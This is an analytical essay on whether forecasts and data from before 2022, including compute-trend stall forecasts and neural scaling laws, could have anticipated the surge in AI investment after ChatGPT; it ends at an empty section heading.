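# Signals before 2022 that pointed toward a surge in AI investment

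## The growth of AI computing, the surge, and how to test a signal

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until their output fits a mass of example data. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is done on specialized chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts studied how fast the cost of this arithmetic was rising and argued that it could not keep up that pace for long. On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and investment in AI chips, data centers and companies grew to a scale that almost none of those analysts had planned for.

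Some evidence that might have warned of the surge in AI investment was in print before 2022. To judge how useful it was to someone who did not know what was coming, we need to measure the surge and set rules for weighing old evidence.

### Training compute up to 2018

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication. A high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year performs about 1.1 × 10^21 operations, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI computing, lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or as many as some 450,000 such cards would perform in a year.

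Much of the forecasting argument goes back to *AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018. In it, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute behind well-known results from 2012 onward. When a paper gave enough detail, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilization, usually a third. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough for a quantity growing this fast. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the series, trained for five to six days on two GPUs. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that ended it, took 300,000 times as much compute. On the fitted trend, training compute doubled every 3.4 months.

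A doubling time of 3.4 months means about 3.5 doublings a year, so the yearly growth factor is 2^3.53, or about 11.5. OpenAI wrote "roughly a factor of 10 each year". AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, or a yearly factor of 10.8. Small differences in the yearly factor compound, so five years of growth at 10 give a factor of 100,000, while five years at 11.5 give about 200,000. Doubling every 18 months, the usual reading of Moore's Law, would have produced only a 12-fold rise over the whole period.

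Better chips explain part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The debate over whether the trend could continue therefore became a debate about money. OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. It compared that with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year and concluded that absolute limits were far off. It also pointed out that most neural-network computing went into inference, the running of finished models for users, so companies could redirect or afford much larger fleets of chips if there was "sufficient economic incentive". OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term. Forecasters who predicted a stall started from the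 same growth rate and estimated how soon the cost would exceed any budget.

The 3.4-month doubling did not last. Multiplying AlexNet's compute by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10^23 operations for AlphaGo Zero. Nearly eight years later, Grok 4 used about 3,300 times as much, an average increase of slightly less than threefold a year. This comparison understates later growth because AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts of compute for its time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which follows language models from 2020, reports fivefold growth a year. By either estimate, anyone who said in 2018 that compute could not keep growing elevenfold a year was right about the pace, which is a separate question from what happened to investment.

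### What one run costs, and why AI investment is a far larger sum

Estimates of what the same training run cost can differ by a factor of twenty, depending on how the hardware is counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives two figures for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that finished training in August 2022. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. But chips keep most of their value after a run, so the paper's preferred figure counts only the value they lose during it. The paper assumes they lose value at the rate newer chips get cheaper per operation, about 28% a year, which means a three-month run uses up about 8% of their starting value. For GPT-4, this amortized cost was $40 million, including electricity.

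Cottier and colleagues consider their purchase estimates accurate to within a factor of two and their amortized estimates to within a factor of three or four. Both figures cover only the final training run. Including experiments and failed attempts raises the amortized hardware cost of developing GPT-4 to $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3, excluding staff pay.

The distinction matters for reading old forecasts. OpenAI's 2018 figure of "single digit millions" was a purchase price, so it should be compared with GPT-4's $800 million purchase price. That comparison shows more than hundredfold growth in under five years, whereas using GPT-4's $40 million figure would suggest only about tenfold growth.

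Even the purchase price is a small part of AI investment, the total that goes into AI chips, data centers and companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Final runs made up 23% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Serving users adds further costs. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute.

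The largest training run can shrink even while total spending on computing grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. That same year, OpenAI's spending on research computing was projected to rise from $5 billion to $9 billion. Someone could therefore forecast the size of the largest run correctly and still be badly wrong about AI investment, or the reverse.

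### The size of the surge

Two measures can stand for the outcome, and the first is the cost of the largest training run. In 2022 that was about $40 million, the amortized estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates $490 million for Grok 4, whether it multiplies 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of around $2 per chip-hour or adds depreciation and power. xAI's public statements about the run were vague, so the number of chip-hours is a guess. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the record cost from Epoch's database up to July 2026 and still finds it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's. Developers do not publish these costs, so a more expensive run may well be missing from every database.

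Taken at face value, that is a twelvefold rise. Rental prices were about twice as high as amortized costs in Cottier and colleagues' sample, so a comparison using only rental prices might put GPT-4 nearer $80 million and show only a sixfold rise. A twelvefold rise between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and Grok 4's in July 2025 is growth of about 2.9 times a year. Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend of 2.4 times a year to frontier runs since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9. Either way, the cost of the largest run was already growing at roughly this pace well before ChatGPT.

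The other measure is the combined capital spending of the four largest cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Their spending covers most of the surge, since these four and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. According to their annual reports, the four spent roughly $150 billion in 2022. Amazon spent about $64 billion, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta about $31 billion each, and Microsoft about $24 billion in its financial year to June. For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance to $720 to $740 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years before. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four spent over $210 billion, more than in all of 2022.

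This is a nearly fivefold increase in four years, and it understates the growth in AI spending. Capital spending also covers ordinary cloud servers and the warehouses, delivery vans and offices that made up much of Amazon's total in 2022, so the part that went to AI must have grown faster than the whole. Spending rose even more steeply at AI developers such as Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

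According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, within a year or so of ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A forecaster in 2022 could have correctly predicted the cost of the largest training run by extending its trend and still have missed the level of AI investment by hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

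### Judging old forecasts with the answer in hand

Anyone who looks for early signs of the surge today already knows that it happened, which distorts the search. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. People who know an outcome overrate how predictable it was. The classic source is Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a little-known event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Students whose account ended with a British victory gave it 57.2% when asked how likely it had been. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether or not it was the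 true one. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the increase was still 9.2 points.

The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the British had lost thought it rather unimportant. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A search for early signals of the AI investment surge risks the same bias, because the searcher already knows that the surge happened.

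His exact numbers deserve some caution. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat his work. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but two later attempts failed. Hundreds of other papers have studied the bias, in settings from medical diagnosis to labor disputes, so the failures cast doubt on this design more than on the bias itself.

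Four questions help to keep the bias in check when deciding whether a forecasting failure was foreseeable.

1. Was the evidence public when the forecaster wrote? GPT-4 finished training three months before ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI disclosed this only in 2023. Nobody can fault a forecast from the autumn of 2022 for leaving it out.
2. Was the evidence likelier if a surge was coming than if none was? A fact that fits both futures equally well is no signal, however prophetic it looks now.
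3. Did anyone draw the conclusion in writing at the time? If so, the inference was within reach. This is the least decisive of the four, since one writer among many can be lucky and an easy inference can go unmade, but a dated page is better evidence than anyone's memory of what they expected.
4. Did the evidence support the size and date of the surge, or only its direction? "Spending will rise" was a safe thing to believe in 2021 and would have prepared nobody for $700 billion a year.

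A failure was foreseeable if properly weighing the public evidence would have prevented it or made it much smaller. The outcome was a genuine surprise if that evidence gave no good reason to expect something of that size or at that date.

The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if a surge is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. For the second question, a signal is "properly weighed" when a forecaster multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. In an invented example, a forecaster in 2021 gives a surge a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that a big company has doubled its order for AI chips. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if a surge was coming and a 30% chance if not, since companies buy chips for many reasons. The ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability rises from 10% to about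 18%. Even though the signal was real and she read it correctly, she should still think a surge is unlikely.

To reach even odds she would need a ratio of 9. Three independent signals of strength 2 would bring her to 47%. But signals from one industry are seldom independent, and if all three reflected the same few companies' enthusiasm, together they might raise the odds little more than one would. Fischhoff calculated the same kind of ratio for his students and found that hearing an outcome multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.96 on average, and by more when the outcome had seemed unlikely. So when a fact from 2021 looks today as though it should have doubled the odds of a surge, the doubling may come entirely from knowing how things turned out.

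*AI and Compute* is a fair test case because it was public in 2018 and concluded that the growth could well continue for several more years. It was weaker evidence of a coming surge than it now looks, because the cost of the largest runs could rise steeply before a boom or shortly before hitting a ceiling. It also did not estimate how much money would be spent. Its case for continued growth rested on an economic incentive that no AI product had yet shown to exist on anything like the scale required.

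## The arithmetic behind the stall forecasts

In 2018 no AI product had shown that anyone would pay for training runs a thousand times larger. The first people to extend OpenAI's trend therefore asked an easier question: when would a single run cost more than anyone could afford? Their answers were stall forecasts, predictions that growth in training compute, or in spending on it, would soon slow sharply. Almost all of them come down to one formula:

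years left = log10(spending ceiling ÷ current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

The logarithm counts how many times the cost can grow tenfold before it reaches the ceiling. A cost of $10 million can do so three times before reaching a ceiling of $10 billion, so if each step takes a year, the trend has three years left. A ceiling ten times higher would add only one more year. The answer therefore depends much less on the ceiling, which nobody knew, than on the growth rate, which the early forecasters all took from the same OpenAI post.

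### Carey's countdown

Carey (2018) did the full calculation in *Interpreting AI compute trends* in July 2018, two months after OpenAI published. The calculation needs a starting cost, a growth rate and a ceiling.

The starting cost of about $10 million covered all the experiments behind AlphaGo Zero as well as the final run, and was based on rough evidence. Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, the Google-owned lab that built the program, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects also used that hardware. Renting the same chips from Google's cloud for the final run would also have cost about $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that.

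How fast the cost of the largest training run rises depends on the growth in compute and the fall in its price. Training compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years, or by 1.03 powers of ten a year. The price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the recent one, which subtracts 0.25 or 0.08 powers of ten a year. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising by 0.78 to 0.95 powers of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Carey's published range is 1.1 to 1.4 years because a footnote mistakenly uses 0.97 instead of its inverse, 1.03. This error makes the dates below less than half a year too late, except the last, 2028, which is about ten months too late.

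Carey set the ceiling for a private company at $20 billion, close to the yearly research and development budgets of Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion). The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak and twice the share NASA took during the Apollo program.

Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes log10(2,000), or 3.3, tenfold increases. At 1.13 to 1.39 years each, these would take 3.7 to 4.6 years, which Carey rounded to 3.5 to 4.5. Private companies would therefore stop keeping up with the trend between early 2022 and early 2023. The government had room for 4.3 tenfold increases, which would take five to six years. If new specialized chips made computing a thousand times cheaper on top of the ordinary trend, they would allow three more tenfold increases and move the latest possible end of the trend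 to about 2028.

Carey presented these figures as upper bounds and added that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than expected. Only an economy growing tenfold a year could sustain the trend much beyond a decade. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a House committee that he expected the trend to last five more years, which Carey called a bold prediction. Carey thought the largest runs might keep growing slowly after the trend ended, at the pace of Moore's Law.

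### What low returns would imply

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel accepted the countdown but argued that OpenAI's data was a reason to expect slower progress, whereas many people had taken it as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. AI's achievements by 2018 were already known, and the news was how much computing they had taken. If researchers had used more compute than anyone realized, each unit of it had achieved less than people thought. Such fast growth in compute was also harder to sustain, so progress should slow fairly soon, and at a disappointing level. Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people interpret such figures the same way in other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry when research budgets grow exponentially but the flow of new drugs stays level.

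*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, disputed part of this. It treats an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, so if compute is larger than people thought, their estimate of capability or of algorithm quality has to change. Garfinkel kept capability fixed and lowered the estimate of algorithm quality. But nobody measures capability precisely, so part of the correction could be a higher estimate of capability. The post conceded that Garfinkel's approach was probably the right default. It also counted Carey's timeline from AlphaGo Zero's release in October 2017 and gave private companies about two and a half more years. Even that might be too generous, since companies might hold their research budgets roughly constant, although a footnote points out that Amazon and Google were both raising theirs.

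Garfinkel's argument is an incomplete guide to investment. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger training run compares its cost with what the finished model could earn. Low past returns per operation do not settle that comparison when the largest project costs $10 million and Google's research budget is more than a thousand times as large.

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, did put a limit on what companies would pay. In July 2019, VentureBeat's *Facebook VP* (2019) quoted him as expecting compute to keep growing, but more slowly, because nobody could keep pace with a tenfold rise every year. By December he was more specific, telling Wired that top experiments cost seven figures and that "it's not going to go to nine or 10 figures, it's not possible", as reprinted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*. His ceiling was therefore below $100 million, less than a two-hundredth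 of Carey's, and he was close to one of the world's largest AI budgets.

### The 2022 version

By January 2022 the earliest of these deadlines had arrived. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) reused OpenAI's title and its 3.4-month doubling time. They priced a petaFLOPS-day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, at about $450, based on Google's cloud rates. At that price, training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $1.65 million if its chips never idled, though they thought $4.6 million was closer to the actual cost. The trend line projected a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million.

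Reaching US GDP, about $26 trillion, from there takes 4.8 tenfold increases. At 0.94 years each, they take four and a half years, so the line crosses GDP in June 2026. If chips got cheaper, so that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the line would cross only 11 months later, in May 2027.

| Ceiling | Amount | When the trend reaches it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest corporate research budgets | $20 billion | Early 2022 to early 2023 | Carey |
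| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 | Lohn and Musser |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 | Lohn and Musser |
| 1% of US GDP | $200 billion | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | Carey |
| One year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 | Lohn and Musser |
| Every AI chip in every data center for three years | (no price) | December 2025 | Lohn and Musser |
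| US GDP | about $26 trillion | June 2026 to May 2027 | Lohn and Musser |

The two sets of dates differ partly because Lohn and Musser used such low prices that a run of AlphaGo Zero's size would cost less than $1 million. They also put the cost of Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, while Carey put it at 0.5%. Because the trend is so steep, this fourfold difference changes the forecast date by only about seven months.

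The chip limit rests on a separate estimate by Lohn and Musser that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. They started from Nvidia's total shipments and assumed that 37% of its units went to data centers because 37% of its revenue came from there. They thought the figure was probably too high, since data-center chips cost far more than gaming chips. Even a supply ten times larger would have delayed the limit only to December 2026.

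Lohn and Musser also worried about engineering, because the largest models no longer fit on one chip. A single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), took up 280 GPUs, which had to keep passing results to one another. They thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

Lohn and Musser also priced a hypothetical GPT-4 a hundred times the size of GPT-3. They estimated that it would cost about $200 million and need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute. That compute equals 3.9 × 10^25 operations, within a factor of two of the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives for the real GPT-4. The match is partly luck, since the real model probably had far fewer parameters and learned from more data. Still, their cost estimate for the next frontier model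 was good, and it was a hundredth of Carey's private ceiling. They suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to selling products built on GPT-3, but OpenAI finished training it seven months later.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend was "likely to break soon" and that compute would keep growing, but more slowly. They advised governments to prioritize talent over outspending rivals on computing power, because they expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute.

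### The trend had already broken

The same report contains evidence that the trend line no longer fitted. Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. But by their own count, a model on the trend line would have used 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 was released, and GPT-3 had used about 3,600.

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added recent large models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. The compute of the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required training a model with about a hundred times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

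That verdict depended on very few models and on uncertain estimates of their compute. Lyzhov estimated that one of the largest, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, used 2 × 10^23 operations. One commenter pointed to an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. Another argued that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22. The highest estimate is forty times the lowest.

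In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated training compute for 123 notable systems from 1952 onward. They found that it had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown fourfold a year. They treated the largest models, which companies began to release in late 2015, as a separate group. These models initially used about a hundred times as much training compute as the rest, and their compute doubled about every ten months. With only 16 models in the group, the 95% interval for that doubling time ran from 8 to 17 months.

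By early 2022, careful analyses had put the doubling time at 3.4 months, six months, ten months or more than two years. Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used far more compute than anything before them. OpenAI's series ends with AlphaGo Zero, which makes growth look steep, while Lyzhov's comparison starts with it, which makes the following years look flat. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. When they followed only record-setting models after 2016 and left out the two AlphaGo programs, they got 7.5 months. Epoch AI later found that the pair "single-handedly warp the trend" among frontier models.

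Several of the same researchers then repeated Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling. With chips improving at the slow recent rate, a tenfold rise in cost takes 1.9 years instead of about one. Carey's 4.3 tenfold increases from $10 million to $200 billion then take just over eight years, which matches the least favorable of the researchers' three scenarios. The other two allowed for faster progress in chips and lasted 12 and 18 years. The researchers gave the eight-year scenario a weight of 75%. After each scenario's end date, they assumed that growth would slow to the rate of Moore's Law, with a doubling every 20 months. Using the ten-month doubling for the largest models would have lengthened the eight years to about fifteen.

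Correcting the growth rate alone moved the projected end of the trend from about 2023 to 2030 or later, without assuming a richer government or a bigger budget. Every number needed for the correction was public nine months before ChatGPT's release.

### Three claims inside one forecast

People who cite the stall forecasts often merge three claims: that the 3.4-month doubling could not last, that growth would fall back toward the pace of chip improvement, and that spending would level off. Carey argued for the first and expected the second to follow. Lohn and Musser also argued for the first, and their policy advice makes the most sense if something like the other two also holds. Pesenti's limit of under $100 million is a version of the third.

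The forecasters who predicted a stall were right that the compute used in the largest training runs could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. If it had kept that pace after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

Training compute kept growing much faster than chips improved, at least up to 2025. If spending on the largest training run had stayed flat, compute would have grown only about as fast as chips got cheaper. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the dashboard shows since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets account for about three quarters of that growth.

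Even the projection that delayed the return to Moore's Law until 2030 or later was too low. Its central estimate for the largest training run of 2025 was 8 × 10^25 operations, and the top of its range was 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, more than six times the central estimate. The researchers had warned against reading their projection of past trends as a prediction.

Evidence from 2026 is more ambiguous. No run larger than Grok 4's has become public in more than a year. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* Anthropic's December disclosure that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. That limit is a fifth of Grok 4's total. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.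 The growth of single runs may finally be slowing, or companies may be keeping their largest runs secret.

Spending did not level off as forecast. Single runs passed Pesenti's limit within a few years. OpenAI says it spent about $100 million on GPT-4, a figure that Lohn (2023) uses in *Scaling AI*, and Grok 4 cost several times that. Total spending on computing exceeded the ceilings by even more. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Carey had assumed that the richest companies in the world might put at most $20 billion into one experiment. OpenAI, which was small in 2018, and Anthropic, which did not exist then, each now spend roughly twice that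 or more on computing in a year. The comparison is loose, since Carey's limit applied to one experiment and these sums cover all of a company's computing. But it shows that the research budgets of 2017 were a poor basis for a ceiling, because they reflected what research was worth to the companies then and could grow once AI began to earn money.

### Whether any ceiling slowed the trend

A forecast of a slowdown can be right even if its explanation is wrong. In the formula, costs grow without slowing until they reach the ceiling. If the ceiling ended the trend, the largest runs should have cost billions of dollars when growth slowed.

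Epoch AI followed the ten largest models at each date, leaving out the two AlphaGo programs, and found that growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The 80% interval for the date of the slowdown runs from October 2016 to August 2019. The largest projects then cost about $10 million, roughly a two-thousandth of Carey's $20 billion ceiling for private companies. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, about a fortieth of the ceiling. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from there, it will reach $20 billion around the middle of 2028, more than five years after Carey's last date for private companies.

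Chip supply did not impose the limit either, at least as Lohn and Musser defined it. Epoch AI's total and growth rate for 2025 imply that by the end of 2024 the world's AI chips had the combined power of nearly 7 million H100s, the chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours are less than half of one percent of what that many H100s could provide in a year. Lohn and Musser also held yearly supply fixed, but world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If supply grew that fast, even the old 3.4-month trend would have taken nearly eight years from the end of 2021 to exhaust it, instead of four.

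Scarcity may still have slowed individual developers. Sevilla and colleagues list the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 among the possible causes of the slowdown, along with budget limits, the difficulty of building very large clusters, and big models that companies kept private. Some graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price in 2021. But the slowdown began before the shortage, so the shortage could at most have prolonged it.

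Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to the end of an overhang rather than to a ceiling. Until about 2018, developers had the money and hardware to build larger systems than anyone had tried to build. Researchers who discovered that larger networks worked better could quickly multiply their compute by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build. This explanation fits the date of the slowdown and the engineering problems that worried Lohn and Musser, though Epoch AI is not confident in it. On this account, the fast growth ended because an easy gain had run out, so the slowdown was not evidence of how much companies would eventually pay.

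In December 2023, Lohn offered diminishing returns as another cause. Raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programming problems that a model solved from about 65% to 75%, and on the same curve a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 90%. The gap between OpenAI's successive GPT models had also doubled each time, from 250 days to 500 to 1,000. Those returns come from models around the time of GPT-4, so they are not evidence of what developers were thinking in 2018. Lohn was right that the largest runs were growing more slowly than in the 2010s, but this had not held back AI investment, and quarterly sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold during 2023.

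The ceiling argument still holds in a better form, which uses the old formula with a measured ceiling that also grows. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the whole industry's. For the companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, the same exception that Carey made in 2018.

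## Scaling laws and what they implied about returns on spending

The stall forecasters compared the cost of a training run with the money available for it. Most paid little attention to the return on a larger run, although a company that expects a good return can raise its budget. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu and at OpenAI measured part of that return. They found scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. The formulas were public well before ChatGPT, and people could use them to argue for or against much larger training runs.

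### How researchers measure a scaling law

To find a scaling law, researchers train many small models, plot their errors on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it to sizes nobody has tried. Each step on a logarithmic axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, did this at Baidu for translation, language modeling (predicting the next word or character), image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled the training data for each task and cut it into portions, each about twice as large as the last. For each portion they tried many model sizes and settings, and kept the model with the lowest error on examples held back from training. Then they plotted that error against the amount of data. Over most of the range the points fell close to a straight line, which on such axes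 means a power law:

error = a × data^(−b)

The exponent b measures how steep the line is. For image classification it was about 0.31, so ten times as many images cut the error in half. For predicting words it was only 0.066, so ten times as much text cut the error by 14%. Better network designs lowered the whole line without making it steeper, so even the lab with the best design had to keep multiplying its data by the same factor to get the same percentage cut in error.

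The power-law trend between training data and error cannot hold at every scale. With very little data a model can only guess, and with enough data its error must approach a floor that further training cannot lower. Hestness and colleagues did not reach that floor on any real task, though their experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

Hestness and colleagues varied the data by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and did not plot error against compute, but they measured how the best model size grew with the data, which allows a rough conversion. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data. For word models, the best size grew as data^0.69, so compute grew as data^1.69, which implies that error fell as compute^(−0.039). OpenAI measured an exponent of −0.050 two years later. In December 2017, five months before OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, Hestness and colleagues pointed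 out that organizations could use such curves to project the compute needed for a given accuracy and to decide how much computing capacity to add.

### OpenAI's formula for compute

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues plotted the performance of language models against the compute used to train them in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers, the kind of network behind OpenAI's GPT models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one).

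The scaling laws used loss as their measure of error. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and adjusting the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A small model gets through many tokens on a given budget but soon stops improving. A large one learns more from each token but sees fewer of them. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each budget. Those lowest losses formed a straight line across eight orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of 100 million:

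loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ compute)^0.050

Compute here is measured in petaFLOPS-days, and the formula assumes plenty of data and a well-chosen model size. The unadjusted measurements gave a slightly steeper exponent of 0.057. Kaplan and colleagues preferred 0.050 for extrapolation because it corrects for the inefficient batch size used in their training runs.

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A hundred times as much cuts it by 21%, and a thousand times as much by 29%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. The table shows the formula applied to five budgets at $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the price from Lohn and Musser's 2022 forecast of a stall.

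| Training compute (petaFLOPS-days) | Cost | Predicted loss | Equally likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | 2.66 | 14 |
| 10 | $4,500 | 2.37 | 11 |
| 100 | $45,000 | 2.11 | 8 |
| 1,000 | $450,000 | 1.88 | 7 |
| 10,000 | $4.5 million | 1.68 | 5 |

The network's shape hardly mattered, since varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that larger models would continue to perform better, and that "big models may be more important than big data".

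### Testing the extrapolation

A line fitted to small models helps in planning a large one only if it still holds at the larger scale, and OpenAI tested this within months. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. Their runs extended the line by two more orders of magnitude of compute, and the loss departed from it only slightly, if at all. This is better evidence than the original fit, because Kaplan and colleagues had published their line four months before the GPT-3 results.

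In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues tested the same law on images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. It held once they added a constant for irreducible loss, the part that comes from unpredictability in the data itself. The compute exponents for the remaining loss ran from 0.10 to 0.19, so ten times as much compute removed between 21% and 35% of it. For language, the fit that included GPT-3 had an exponent of 0.048, almost the same as before. Even with the largest language models, they could not estimate the irreducible loss for text.

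By the end of 2020, published research had reported that loss fell predictably as compute increased, that this relation held when extrapolated a hundredfold, and that it was not limited to text.

### One curve, two conclusions

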